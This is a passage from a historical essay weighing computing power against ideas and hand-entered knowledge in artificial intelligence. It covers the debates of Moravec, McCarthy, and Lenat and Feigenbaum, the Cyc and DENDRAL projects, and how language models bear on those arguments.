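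The work of the Wrights and MacCready supports Moravec's faith in experiment much better than his faith in power. They succeeded with little power by making many cheap trials, while Langley failed despite having plenty of power. Engines still mattered, because nobody made a sustained, controlled flight in a powered aeroplane until they were light enough, and steam engines with their boilers were heavy. The history fits the weak version of the hardware argument, in which power is one necessary ingredient, but gives little reason to think that the supply of power determines when success comes.

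The analogy also breaks down because computing power, unlike an engine's thrust, has an effect only through a program. An engine pushes directly against weight, so a strong enough one will lift even something as badly shaped as a shingle. On a computer a million times as fast, the Cart's program would have overlooked clean white cardboard just as often, in a fraction of a second instead of a quarter of an hour. The faster computer would have helped only if someone had written a different program for it.

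### Turing, Dartmouth and the shortage of programs

People had blamed the programs long before the PDP-10 existed. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing wrote that the problem was mainly one of programming. He thought computers needed more memory but probably not more speed, since their parts already worked about a thousand times as fast as nerve cells. Brooks, in *The Origins of "Artificial Intelligence"*, recounts that Turing expected a machine with a billion bits to hold its own in conversation by 2000, and estimated that sixty programmers could write the program in fifty years. Brooks observes that this total of 3,000 programmer-years is tiny compared with the labour behind many present systems.

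Turing's estimate of a billion bits is about a hundred times the memory of the PDP-10 that Moravec used in his calculations. By that estimate, the laboratories of 1976 did not yet have a big enough machine. But a hundredfold shortage of memory would have ended much sooner than a millionfold shortage of speed, and Turing expected the programming to take half a century.

McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon took a similar position in August 1955, in the proposal for the Dartmouth summer workshop that gave artificial intelligence its name. They allowed that existing computers might be too slow and too small to simulate many of the brain's higher functions. But they wrote that "the major obstacle is not lack of machine capacity" but that nobody knew how to write programs that took full advantage of the machines they had. According to Brooks, only a handful of digital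 computers existed at the time, and none had more than a few tens of kilobytes of memory.

This claim is weaker than the one McCarthy made later, because the proposal ranks two obstacles and leaves open whether the machines of 1955 were adequate. Someone who blames the programs can also underestimate the time needed to write them, just as easily as someone who blames the hardware. McCarthy told the Computer History Museum that he had expected a group of smart people to make substantial progress in one summer, which turned out to be "very much over optimistic".

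Minsky, who later led AI research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, held the same view for decades. In the early 1980s he urged people to be annoyed at how little they knew about how they get ideas, even ordinary ones. In Edge's *Smart Machines*, a chapter from the 1990s, he discussed the theories of mind of Freud, Piaget and the gestalt psychologists. He thought these theories were too complex to test by watching people under controlled conditions. He argued that computers had become powerful enough to simulate minds of that kind, if someone could describe them clearly enough to program.

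Most of the difficulty lies in meeting that condition. Minsky still gave hardware some credit, since in the same passage he dated the real growth of AI to the 1960s, when faster machines and larger memories arrived. If computers make it possible to test psychological theories that were previously untestable, they are helping psychology in roughly the way Moravec wanted them to help AI.

### McCarthy's answer to the raw-power essay

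Moravec dated his essay 12 May 1976, and by 29 May McCarthy had written a page of notes in reply, *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). He doubted Moravec's conclusions in general. He saw no guarantee that existing ideas in AI would produce human-level intelligence or vision even with a billion times the processing power of the time, a thousand times more than Moravec was asking for. He also said that existing computers could achieve human-level intelligence, and perhaps human-level vision, if people programmed them well enough.

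McCarthy's doubt that the ideas of 1976 would be enough is much safer than his statement that a PDP-10 could think like a person. He could support the doubt just by pointing out that nobody had shown the ideas were enough. To establish the statement about the PDP-10, he would have needed the program, or at least an estimate of how much computing it would require, which he didn't give.

He then conceded that the *shortest* path to artificial intelligence "may well include the million-fold increase" that Moravec proposed. These three opinions are compatible, since a sufficiently brilliant program might run on a PDP-10 even if the first program people manage to write needs a far bigger machine. Moravec and McCarthy could therefore both have supported buying faster computers. They disagreed about whether anything essential would still be missing after the computers arrived.

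McCarthy also disputed Moravec's argument from evolution, which treated nerve nets as the natural way to produce complex behaviour because nearly all animals have them. He objected that evolution could not reach every possible design, but added that he might have misread a passage that only compared nerves with hormones. He probably had, since Moravec was explaining there why nerves carry more varied signals than hormones do. The objection is still sound, and it is another reason to doubt that a brain's computing power is the minimum engineers would need.

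On brute force he was blunt. He shared the general optimism, he wrote, but the statement that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were known was "simply false". He supported this with a calculation from Moravec's own figures:

1. Moravec had assumed that human vision applies about 1,000 simple operations to each picture.
2. One operation on a picture of a million points took a PDP-10 about 160 seconds.
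3. The complete processing of one picture would therefore take 1,000 × 160 = 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours.

Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. McCarthy estimated that the KL10, the newer and faster model, would take 32,000 seconds, just under nine hours. Moravec had divided his total by 16 to allow for operations that need not cover the whole picture, and McCarthy thought a program could save more than that. Dividing by 16 alone would cut the KL10's time to 33 minutes.

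A robot cannot wait 44 hours, or even 33 minutes, to find out what is in front of it, but a demonstration could have run that slowly. A single photograph would have been enough, since people can recognise what is in one. A researcher who knew how to do the same by brute force could have fed the photograph to the computer on Friday evening and shown the answer on Monday. Memory would have been tight, because a million points at eight bits each would nearly fill the PDP-10. But by Moravec's figures its disk could transfer that much data in little more than a second, a negligible delay when each operation takes 160 seconds.

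Nobody gave the demonstration because nobody knew what the thousand operations were. McCarthy's calculation is therefore a strong argument against the claim that the methods were known but too slow to use. Moravec left the sentence about brute force unchanged in the 1978 version of his other essay and still gave no examples.

The calculation does much less damage to the argument from experiment. Someone who does not know the thousand operations has to look for them, and that takes many runs. Suppose it takes 10,000, for example 100 versions of the program on 100 pictures each.

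| Computer and method | One picture | 10,000 pictures |
|---|---|---|
| PDP-10 (KA10), every operation on the whole picture | 44 hours | 51 years |
| KL10, every operation on the whole picture | 9 hours | 10 years |
| KL10, with the saving of a factor of 16 | 33 minutes | 7½ months |
| A computer a million times as fast as the KA10, without the saving | 0.16 seconds | 27 minutes |

On the older machine the search would take longer than a career, and on the fast one it would take less than an hour. The third row is a problem for both men's arguments. Seven and a half months is long, but it is within the length of a doctoral project, so on favourable assumptions a determined group could have done the work in the 1970s. The group would have needed the whole computer, because with only a tenth of it under time sharing, the same runs would have taken more than six years.

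The figure of 10,000 is an illustration, because nobody knew how many trials the problem would take. In the exchange with Hanson, Moravec offered an upper limit for intelligence as a whole, estimating that evolution had produced natural intelligence in at most about 10¹⁸ survival experiments, including the failures. At a thousand trials per second, that many would take over 30 million years. He expected engineers to need far fewer, since they had already covered much of the same ground, but he could not say how many.

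Without that number, neither side could settle the question by arithmetic. A computer a million times as fast lets researchers make a million times as many trials, but they may still find nothing if they are trying the wrong kind of program. McCarthy thought they probably were, while Moravec thought they would notice and try something else, as people had done in other branches of engineering.

### Fast enough for reasoning, too slow for seeing

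McCarthy had not changed his mind by 2007, when he wrote in his introduction that the computers of thirty years before had been fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". He gave this as his own opinion and mentioned that some people thought AI needed much faster computers as well as new ideas. He added that whenever people outperform computers at some task, or computers need a great deal of computing to do as well as people, the program's designers do not understand the mechanisms that would do the task efficiently.

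The rule makes his view hard to refute, because a program that fails and one that succeeds by brute force both count as evidence that the designers lacked understanding. The rule also assumes that there is an efficient mechanism to understand, which Moravec doubted. The brain's example does not settle whether there is one, since by most estimates the brain itself does a great deal of computing.

McCarthy could at least point to ideas that faster machines would never have supplied. In ordinary mathematical logic, a conclusion that follows from some facts still follows when one adds more facts. People, however, who are told that an animal is a bird infer that it can fly, then withdraw that conclusion when they learn it is a penguin. Starting in the 1970s, McCarthy and others worked out forms of logic that allow a program to withdraw conclusions in this way, which a computer running the old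 logic could not have done at any speed.

In his interview for the Computer History Museum, McCarthy gave an example of an idea that was still missing. Ernest Davis of New York University had posed the problem of two people planning a birthday present for a third. The two must not talk about the present in front of her or leave it where she will find it. McCarthy wanted a general account of what it means to keep a secret, from which a program could work out such precautions. He did not believe any learning program of the time could acquire the concept from experience, because such programs learned to classify things but did not learn to describe them.

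He thought progress depended on ideas of this kind, and nobody can predict when someone will have one, so he gave no date for human-level AI. Commenting on Kurzweil's short timetable, he said that the chapter on AI in *The Singularity Is Near* consisted mainly of references to demonstrations.

Later events have weakened part of this argument. Large language models can usually explain how to keep a birthday present secret, and they learned this from enormous quantities of text rather than from a formal theory of secrecy. Similarly, McCarthy wrote in 2007 that programs for the board game Go were very bad because they could not divide a position into parts, analyse each part and then consider how the parts interact, as people do. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Its designers had trained neural networks on records of human games and on games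 the program played against itself, without programming in the method McCarthy described.

In both cases people built a program without first understanding how to do the task, and this worked better than McCarthy had expected. Both programs used far more computing than a PDP-10 could have provided. McCarthy could still be right that a PDP-10 would be enough, since a more efficient program might exist. But his statement gave little help to anyone trying to find out how to build an intelligent machine.

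Moravec had answered the same view in April 2000, in an essay that appears under "The AI Debate" in his *Supplemental commentary for ROBOT*. He wrote that some AI researchers believed computers were powerful enough and only hard conceptual problems stood in the way. He thought this could seem plausible for reasoning but was "preposterous for sensing". Human eyes and ears take in megabytes of raw data every second, and a program has to weigh thousands or millions of hypotheses to make sense of such data.

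The arithmetic supports him here. Processing a million points ten times a second means handling 10 million points per second, and a PDP-10 could execute only about a million instructions per second, too few even to look at each point once. So it is very hard to see how the computers of 1977 could have matched human sight at human speed. McCarthy had been more careful in 1976, when he claimed only that they could "perhaps" do it.

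On reasoning, the two men disagreed less than their language suggests. Moravec granted in 2000 that programs with humanlike intelligence might conceivably run on existing computers. But he thought writing one could take lifetimes of work by world-class geniuses, and he suspected it was harder still. He objected to the whole approach because he saw conscious reasoning as a thin layer on top of much larger unconscious processes. In the exchange with Hanson, he said McCarthy had made a "giant mistake" by trying to get full intelligence from that layer alone, as had Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who wrote some of the first reasoning programs.

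In the 2000 essay he also explained how speed and ingenuity can substitute for each other. Like Bostrom, he noted that imitating a brain neuron by neuron would take more computing than his own estimate allowed, but less understanding. At the other extreme, a much more abstract program for intelligence might need far less computing but would be the hardest to discover.

This is a better argument than the claim about known brute-force methods because it does not require anyone to have a solution already. Each increase in computing power makes more programs good enough, including some that are easier to find. The argument also explains McCarthy's concession about the shortest path. Researchers would still need ideas, however. Even imitating single neurons requires good models of them and a complete map of their connections, which have to come from neuroscience.

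### Whether programs kept pace with computers

In 1998 Moravec claimed that AI keeps pace with researchers' computers. His best evidence came from thirty years of machine vision. With 1 MIPS, he wrote, a program could follow a white line or a white spot. With 10 MIPS it could follow a patch of complex grey shading, as guided missiles did, and with 100 MIPS it could follow a road. He thought 1,000 MIPS would be enough for a rough sense of three-dimensional space, and 10,000 MIPS for finding objects in clutter.

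The last of these was a forecast, but it had an unusually good basis. Existing programs could pick objects out of a jumbled bin in about an hour at 10 MIPS, and at 10,000 MIPS they would take under four seconds. This is exactly the sort of slow demonstration that McCarthy had demanded in 1976, a working method that lacked only speed. The forecast also shows how much more cautious Moravec's claim had become, because finding a part in a bin falls far short of human vision.

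A proof from 1996 fits the same pattern in reasoning, where McCarthy's position was supposed to be strongest. The program EQP, at Argonne National Laboratory, proved an algebra conjecture by Herbert Robbins that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. It took five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer. By the same measure, a PDP-10 would have needed nearly five years, and a laboratory was unlikely to commit its only large computer for that long without knowing whether a proof would appear. But proving a theorem, like playing Kalah, has definite rules and a clear test of success.

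But people had to write most programs by hand. Kurzweil, in a discussion published by Edge, estimated that programmers' productivity doubled about every six years, while the performance of processors for their price doubled about every year. He based the first figure on his own companies, where three or four people could do in a few months what 25 years earlier had taken a dozen or more people at least a year. At those rates, processors improve a millionfold for their price in 20 years, while programmers become only about ten times as productive. This is a serious problem for Moravec's 1976 assumption that software development would keep pace. Kurzweil called the hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition", and expected to learn the remaining methods by studying the brain.

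By 1998 Moravec had a different answer to the software objection, which he had not relied on in the raw-power essay. At 1 MIPS, he observed, the best programs were carefully crafted by hand. At 100 MIPS a program could weigh many hypotheses and had so many adjustable numbers that a learning procedure set them better than "the overburdened programmers" could. Programs that read printed text had gone through this change. The good ones of the late 1980s, on 10-MIPS computers, used hand-designed detectors for parts of letters. After computers passed 100 MIPS, programs appeared that could learn unusual typefaces from examples, and the latest programs learned everything from examples.

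With learning, faster computers can help produce programs directly. A person still chooses the general form of the program and the procedure that adjusts it, and the machine sets the rest from examples. A faster machine can adjust more numbers and use more examples. The comparison with an engine and a shingle begins to look fair here, because added power can improve the result even when the person supplying it has no new idea.

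The timing alone does not prove that the computers were responsible. In the 1990s there were also more researchers, and they had more data and new methods. Hanson's suspicion that Moravec had picked the fields most likely to fit his claim also applies to the vision examples. Others have since tried to measure how much of the progress came from hardware.

The history of neural networks partly supports both sides. Brooks dates back-propagation, the procedure by which most neural networks learn, to the 1980s, though Paul Werbos had described a version in his 1974 doctoral thesis. Networks of the 1980s usually had two or three layers. Those that became famous as "deep learning" had the same basic structure but as many as 12 layers. Brooks attributes their success to much faster computers after thirty years of progress, a clever change to the rule by which each artificial neuron responds to its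 inputs, and a method of training the network in stages.

McCarthy's doubt that a billion times the computing power of 1976 would be enough can now be tested, because ten modern graphics cards together have roughly that speed by their maker's ratings. Nobody has obtained human-level vision or intelligence by running the AI programs of 1976 on them, so he was right about the ideas then in general use. But the most important later idea, back-propagation, looked like only a modest success for decades. Researchers in the 1980s could run it only on small networks and small sets of examples, where it often did no better than simpler methods. They had no practical way to find out how much better it would work on a larger scale until they had the computers to try it.

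## The claim that knowledge matters more than speed

Moravec thought AI was short of computing power, and McCarthy thought it was short of ideas. Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987) argued in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* that programs performed badly because they knew too little about the world, and that people should tell them more. Feigenbaum had been building expert systems at Stanford since the 1960s. Lenat had moved to MCC, a research consortium of American companies in Austin, Texas, where he was entering common-sense knowledge by hand into a program called Cyc.

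### The knowledge principle

Lenat and Feigenbaum's knowledge principle holds that a program is highly competent "primarily because of the specific knowledge that it can bring to bear". They counted methods and rules of thumb as knowledge, along with facts. They stressed the word "specific" because they thought general methods, such as search or logical deduction, do too little to narrow the possibilities.

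Lenat and Feigenbaum defined intelligence as the power to quickly find an adequate solution in what looks to an observer like an immense number of possibilities. On this definition, someone who already knows where to look will seem clever while hardly searching. Other researchers had used the trade-off between knowledge and search to argue for more search. Lenat and Feigenbaum pointed out that it supports more knowledge equally well, since a search can be hard to repeat and its result is easy to store. As an example, they wrote that most people know about electricity but few have flown a kite in a thunderstorm.

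They described three thresholds that a program passes as it learns more about a task:

- At the well-formedness threshold, it knows just enough to state the problem.
- At the competence threshold, it performs like an ordinary practitioner. Up to this point, each new piece of knowledge helps more than the one before.
- At the total expert threshold, it can handle almost all the rare cases, and further knowledge seldom makes a difference.

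They claimed that 50 to 1,000 if-then rules are enough for competence at many useful tasks, and that the same number again takes a program most of the way to the last threshold. If so, a small program on a modest computer can do a specialist's work. But they sketched the curve rather than plotting measurements from real programs.

Their boldest claim was that "Knowledge is All There Is". They thought AI already understood deduction, induction and analogy well enough that intelligent behaviour would need no sophisticated new method of control. This contradicts McCarthy, who thought new ideas were needed, as much as it contradicts Moravec. They also argued that strategies for choosing what to do next are knowledge too, which a simple program can apply like any other. That makes the claim hard to test, because anyone who discovers a missing method can relabel it as missing knowledge.

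They dismissed the trend towards faster and more parallel machines as a kind of aestheticism, the wish for intelligence to have a simple secret. They wrote that a million people working on a cure for cancer would not find it in a fifth of a second, because the experiments take months and each round depends on the results of the last. A faster computer cuts the time for a task by a constant factor, but the exponential growth of a search soon cancels that gain. They made an exception for tasks with a fixed target, such as beating every human at chess.

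### DENDRAL and the 43 million processors

Their main example was DENDRAL, a program that Feigenbaum and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg began at Stanford in 1965 with Bruce Buchanan and the chemist Carl Djerassi. A chemist often knows how many atoms of each element a molecule contains but not how they are joined. DENDRAL worked out the arrangement from laboratory measurements, chiefly the mass spectrum, which records the weights of the fragments produced when an instrument breaks the molecule apart.

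Lenat and Feigenbaum showed what each kind of knowledge contributed for a molecule of 20 carbon atoms, 43 hydrogen atoms and one nitrogen atom. The last column gives each count divided by the next.

| Knowledge in the program | Possible structures | Reduced by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Limits of three-dimensional space | 42,867,912 | |
| Number of bonds each kind of atom can form | 14,715,814 | 2.9 |
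| Rules of thumb for the mass spectrum | 1,284,792 | 11.5 |
| Basic principles of chemistry | 1,074,648 | 1.2 |
| Rules for nuclear magnetic resonance | 1 | 1,074,648 |

Nuclear magnetic resonance, another laboratory measurement, shows how atoms respond to radio waves in a magnetic field. Each atom's response depends on the atoms around it.

To speed up a blind search by the same factor, Lenat and Feigenbaum observed, one could perhaps build a machine with 43 million processors by 1995. Or one could have talked to some chemists in 1965. At Moravec's normal rate of a tenfold gain every five years, faster hardware would take

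5 × log₁₀(42,867,912) ≈ 38 years

to provide the same speedup, so someone who started waiting in 1965 would have waited until 2003.

The example also suits their side because the number of structures grows exponentially. In molecules of this type and size, each additional carbon atom multiplies the number of structures by about 2.6. A computer a million times as fast could therefore search molecules with only about 14 more carbon atoms in the same time. Knowledge can rule out whole families of structures before the program generates them. Even a machine that could list all 43 million structures in a second would still need chemical knowledge to identify the one in the test tube.

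However, the table somewhat overstates the contribution of the rules. Nearly all of the reduction came in the last step, when the program received both a new measurement of the sample and the rules for reading it, and the rules would have eliminated nothing without that measurement.

Forty-three million is also not a very large number for a computer. Suppose a program generated every structure and used the same chemical rules to test each one, at 100,000 instructions per test. A 1-MIPS PDP-10 would finish in 50 days, and one of the 500-MIPS computers that AI researchers had in 1998 would finish in about two and a half hours. The program would need the chemical knowledge in either case, but with a faster machine its programmers could have applied that knowledge much less cleverly.

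DENDRAL's builders could also ask chemists how they read a spectrum. Moravec's case for raw power rested mainly on vision, and people can't explain how they recognise a face. Lenat and Feigenbaum listed perception and movement among the tasks to which their principle might not apply. They proposed describing seeing and moving in enough detail for a program to understand people doing them. Such descriptions might help a program follow a story about someone crossing a room, but they would not enable a robot to cross a room itself.

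### What expert systems achieved and where they broke

The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s gave the knowledge principle its best support. Mycin, which Edward Shortliffe developed at Stanford, diagnosed bacterial infections. It worked backward from each possible conclusion, looking for rules that would support it and then for rules that would support those. John McDermott's R1, which Digital Equipment Corporation used from 1981 to configure customers' computers, worked forward from the facts, applying every rule that fitted. Neither method of reasoning was new or subtle, and Lenat and Feigenbaum concluded that the programs' power came from their rules.

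They counted thousands of such systems by 1987, in fields from geology to financial services, including more than a thousand that made a profit. Experts had rarely written down their rules and could not readily put much of their knowledge into words. The builders therefore entered a first set of rules, let the program make mistakes, and asked the experts to correct them. It sometimes helped to ask an expert what he would tell an assistant to do.

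These programs failed abruptly outside their subjects. A program for skin diseases, for example, might diagnose measles if given a description of an old car with reddish spots. Lenat and Feigenbaum also described a program for scheduling machines in a factory. If someone accidentally drilled a hole through the base plate of a milling machine, a person would see that the plate could still hold large parts but that small ones might fall through. The program could not infer this because its builders had given it only the details that scheduling normally requires.

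The builders had also hoped to connect hundreds of expert systems into a more general system. This failed because each program was built on a different simplified model of the world. For instance, one might represent time as a list of shifts and another as a sequence of symptoms.

None of these failures came from a lack of speed. They also did not show that the field had enough methods, since people who noticed the hole in the base plate might have been using a better method of reasoning as well as more facts.

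### The breadth hypothesis

Lenat and Feigenbaum argued that machines lacked the common sense to handle unexpected situations. According to their breadth hypothesis, a system in such a situation must often fall back on more general knowledge or find an analogy in a distant field. For example, an engineer with an unfamiliar faulty circuit can apply general electronics, then compare it to water pipes and look for leaks or breaks, then switch it off and on again, and finally hit it.

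Their other evidence came from language. In "I saw the Statue of Liberty flying over New York", a reader cannot work out who is flying from grammar alone, and has to know about statues, air travel and the size of cargo that aeroplanes carry. A "pen" that contains a box is probably an enclosure, while one that contains ink is for writing. A researcher could give a program enough facts to understand one page, but the program would need others for the next.

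Lenat had also reached this conclusion from his own experiments. His doctoral program AM, finished in 1976, started with about a hundred simple mathematical concepts and a few hundred rules for finding interesting new ones. It rediscovered prime numbers, among other things, then stopped producing worthwhile concepts. Its successor, Eurisko, could also invent new rules. In 1981 and 1982 it helped Lenat win a national tournament of a space-battle game by designing strange fleets. It tested them overnight in simulated battles, and he removed its bad rules in the mornings. He gave it 40 percent of the credit for the first victory.

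Eurisko also stopped finding anything useful, after several thousand hours of computing. Lenat had expected computer time to be the limit and had hoped it would be the way the program represented its knowledge. He concluded instead that the program had started with too little knowledge of the world to keep learning. Moravec had expected faster machines to produce better programs by allowing more experiments, but Eurisko ran its own experiments and still stalled. Other explanations would also fit, because a program can stall when its method for evaluating new ideas is poor.

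Lenat and Feigenbaum estimated that a person's general knowledge amounts to about a million frames, a frame being a structured description of one concept. They thought people could enter them in a decade, with about 200 person-years of work and $50 million. They relied on rough calculations that gave similar totals:

- An encyclopedia of 30,000 articles, at 30 frames each, makes 900,000.
- Marvin Minsky's guess of four new long-term memories an hour, over the 200,000 hours from birth to the age of 21, makes 800,000. This includes the hours a child spends asleep.
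- A Japanese dictionary project was planning for 200,000 words, with a frame for each word in each of a few languages.

These estimates all count things that have names or that someone can remember. A million frames at 1,000 bytes each would take one gigabyte. Moravec, assuming one byte per synapse, estimated the brain's memory at 100 terabytes, which is 100,000 times as much. Lenat and Feigenbaum knew that counting synapses gave much larger numbers, but they set those numbers aside because nobody knew how synapses store memories. If most of what people know is the unspoken skill of seeing, moving and judging, the larger figure may be nearer the truth, and typing that knowledge in would be hopeless.

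### Forty years of Cyc

Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, had already set out the plan to build this store of knowledge. From 1985 to 1988 the team would encode 400 encyclopedia articles, one of each kind. By 1993 it would encode the other 30,000, mostly by copying an earlier article and editing the copy. A typical article was one paragraph long and took one person about a day to encode, so a team of 20 could finish both stages in seven or eight years. After that, Cyc would know enough to learn by reading, and eventually by making discoveries of its own.

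Even short sentences could be ambiguous. Lenat and colleagues found six possible meanings of the statement that grebes, a kind of water bird, have small wings. The wings might be small compared with a metre rule, the wings of other water birds, or the rest of the grebe, for example. The intended meaning in the article was that grebes have smaller wings relative to their bodies than other water birds do. Each meaning needed its own entry in the program's language.

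The Cyc team soon realised that the facts in an encyclopedia were less important than what its writers assumed every reader already knew. Lenat's examples in *CYC* (1995) were that you have to be awake to eat, and that half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter but half a table is not a table. By 1995 the team had entered about a million such statements, using some 100,000 concepts, in a hundred person-years.

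A million statements is not the same as a million frames, so it is hard to say how close Cyc was to the 1987 target. Lenat thought it could soon begin to learn from text, and he had very high hopes for the next ten years. Cyc became a separate company, Cycorp, at the end of 1994 and won its first substantial government contract in 1996. In *Cycorp*, a later profile in MIT Technology Review, Lenat still hoped the program would one day read without help.

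Cyc did find customers. In MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016), the company behind it described a system that looked for insider trading. The system flagged one possible case because an organizational chart showed that two people had sat next to each other years before, and it had a rule that people who sit together know each other. A narrower program might have missed this sensible inference, but Cyc's known commercial uses were mostly work that ordinary expert systems and databases also did.

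According to Yuxi Liu's *Cyc*, a 2025 obituary for the project, Cyc had absorbed 30 million rules, $200 million and 2,000 person-years of work. Liu found no evidence that it had general intelligence. Lenat and Feigenbaum had expected entry by hand to continue at a roughly constant rate while learning accelerated past it as the knowledge base grew, but only the constant rate appeared. By 1995 the team had entered about 10,000 statements per person-year. The average over the whole project was about 15,000, and the later statements may include simple entries that software imported in bulk.

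Few people outside the company could study what went wrong. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) describes Cyc's reception as lukewarm, possibly because the system was closed. The physicist and software maker Stephen Wolfram admired Lenat's persistence and, in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* (2023), called Cyc a "magnificent experiment", but he had never managed to use it. Cyc posted no results on the public tests that researchers use to compare systems. Lenat and Feigenbaum had asked for their claim to be tested by building such a system, and Cyc took far more labour than they had thought necessary. This weakens the argument that Lenat's team built the wrong knowledge base and that a better one would have worked.

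### What McCarthy and Smith objected to

McCarthy admired a draft of the 1987 paper but wanted to know what was new in the knowledge principle. He told Lenat and Feigenbaum that everyone had always accepted that a program needs knowledge of its subject, so they presumably meant something stronger. The published version makes the stronger claim that specific knowledge is the main source of competence and that no new control method is needed, but its evidence came mostly from expert systems in narrow fields.

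McCarthy agreed that expert systems lacked common sense, but he doubted that adding rules would supply it. One such system, Mycin, had no representation of events happening in time, so it could not plan a treatment. It also lacked the fact that bacteria are organisms. He asked whether its builders could add these things or would have to start again with different basic concepts. He guessed that they would need new concepts but could carry over the old rules.

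McCarthy also asked how Cyc would combine subjects that nobody had connected for it. Suppose it has information about horses and children's birthday parties, and someone proposes bringing a horse to a party to give rides. Cyc should raise the questions of whether the horse suits the children's ages, what to do about frightened children, and whether everyone else has to stand and watch. He thought this clearly required logic or something equivalent, and the draft did not explain how Cyc would do it.

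In the published paper, Lenat and Feigenbaum replied in general terms that Cyc's builders were working out how to represent time, space and belief as encyclopedia and newspaper articles required it, and would add new kinds of entry whenever something proved awkward. They also denied that a large knowledge base must be consistent throughout, pointing out that physicists had worked for decades with incompatible wave and particle models of light.

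In practice, Lenat moved a long way towards McCarthy. By 1995 he had found that frames were awkward for statements such as "Austin is between Dallas and San Antonio", which relates three things, or for statements about what one country believes another wants. His team adopted predicate calculus, the standard language of mathematical logic, with extensions. It also stopped attaching a numerical certainty to each statement, after dozens of people had invented numbers that were inconsistent with one another. Most statements were instead treated as true by default, and the program weighed arguments for and against a conclusion. Every statement belonged to an explicit context, so that "you can see people's noses" could be true in daylight and false in total darkness.

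The changes made to Cyc count against the hypothesis that knowledge is all there is. The team repeatedly had to redesign how Cyc represented facts and reasoned from them, and it ended up with more than a thousand specialised reasoning modules because its general one was too slow. Lenat could reply that he found these designs by building a large system, as he and Feigenbaum had recommended, rather than by looking for an elegant theory first.

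Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher of computing, attacked the plan on more basic grounds in *The Owl and the Electric Encyclopedia* (1991), his review of a longer version of the paper. He complained that Lenat and Feigenbaum went from broad intuitions to detailed proposals without the theory that should connect them. He thought the meaning of a statement often depends on who uses it, where and for what purpose, and that an intelligent system has to take part in the world it describes. A printed encyclopedia has meaning only for its readers, and he doubted that an electronic one would be different.

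Lenat and Feigenbaum defended their approach in the same issue of *Artificial Intelligence*. They thought the way to settle such questions was to build the system and see what happened. This was a reasonable answer to the complaint about missing theory, since engineers often succeed before theorists explain why. It was a weaker answer to the point about meaning, because Smith could accept Cyc's correct answers and still deny that Cyc understood them. That dispute resembles the earlier one between Penrose and Searle, and it affects the hardware argument only if the lack of understanding also makes a program perform worse.

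### Knowledge from text

Large language models have the broad knowledge required by the breadth hypothesis, but nobody entered it by hand. Developers train a neural network to predict the next word in an enormous quantity of text, adjusting the numbers inside the network to reduce its errors. To predict well across many passages, the network has to learn much of what the writers knew.

In 1995, Lenat claimed that statistics about which words occur together cannot determine what some pronouns refer to. In "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", "they" refers to the police, but replacing "feared" with "advocated" makes it refer to the demonstrators. He claimed that such cases are trivial for a program that already knows a little about police and demonstrators. Language models now handle these sentences with little difficulty, and they learned to do so from statistical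 patterns, although far richer ones than the word counts of 1995.

Lenat was right that people seldom write down that you have to be awake to eat. But many stories describe people waking up and then having breakfast, and hardly any describe people eating while asleep. A system that reads enough of these stories can learn the fact without ever seeing it stated. Lenat and Feigenbaum thought that a program that starts with almost no knowledge cannot learn quickly. Language models support this in one respect, since they need far more text than a child hears, but they still learned faster than Cyc's staff could enter knowledge by hand.

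This route was not feasible in the 1980s. OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 language model, with about 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. A PDP-10 running at a million operations per second would have needed ten billion years to do this, and a machine with the million PDP-10s that Moravec wanted would have needed ten thousand. Entering knowledge by hand was therefore a sensible bet in 1984, and would have remained one for a long time if computers had stopped improving.

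Language models used computing power to acquire knowledge, although the two sides had treated knowledge and speed as rivals. Lenat and Feigenbaum were right that a capable program needs to know a great deal, and Moravec was right that faster machines would make such programs possible. In their 1987 paper, Lenat and Feigenbaum listed "If only our neural net were big enough" among the idle wishes of researchers who hoped for a simple secret, but size turned out to matter a great deal. The networks also needed methods that did not exist in 1987, such as the transformer, a network design Google researchers published in 2017, so McCarthy's demand for new ideas had some merit.

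Nobody can read through a language model's knowledge and correct an entry, as they can with Cyc's. Lenat and Feigenbaum had wanted much of a program's knowledge to be explicit so that people could do this. Shortly before his death, Lenat returned to the point with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023). They objected that language models produce answers that are plausible but not necessarily correct. A system like Cyc can show every step of its reasoning and where each fact came from. They proposed combining the two, so that a model's fluency and breadth would come with reasoning that people could check.

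*Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* endorsed this criticism in 2025, complaining that the field kept putting more data, training time and graphics chips into generative AI for marginally better results. The gains have turned out to be more than marginal, but a system can improve a great deal and still be unreliable, and a model may give a wrong answer even when it has the relevant fact. Checking a model's answers against explicit rules is a much smaller job than the one Lenat took on in 1984, because the rules need to cover only the subjects where mistakes have serious consequences. Using Cyc itself for this is harder because the system is complex and still belongs to the company.

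## Chess and speech recognition as tests

To compare the value of computing power with the value of knowledge, researchers needed a task in which they could vary each one and measure the effect on a common scale. Chess has such a scale. Under the Elo rating system, a player rated x points above an opponent should score

1 / (1 + 10^(−x/400))

of the available points, counting a draw as half. A lead of 200 points therefore means a score of about 76 percent. As Kenneth Regan explains in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, players call anyone above 2,200 a master, the grandmaster title requires 2,500, and Garry Kasparov's highest rating was 2,851. The equivalent in speech recognition is the error rate for a given vocabulary, which is a rougher measure because some sentences are much easier to predict than others.

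### How a chess program searches

A chess program searches the branching tree of moves and replies to a chosen depth, counted in half-moves (one move by one player). It then scores the positions at the ends of the branches. A typical formula gives 100 for a pawn, 300 to 350 for a knight or bishop, about 500 for a rook and up to 1,000 for a queen, and adjusts the total for features such as the safety of the king. Much of the program's chess knowledge is in this formula. The program works back from the scores to choose its next move, assuming that each side always picks its best option.

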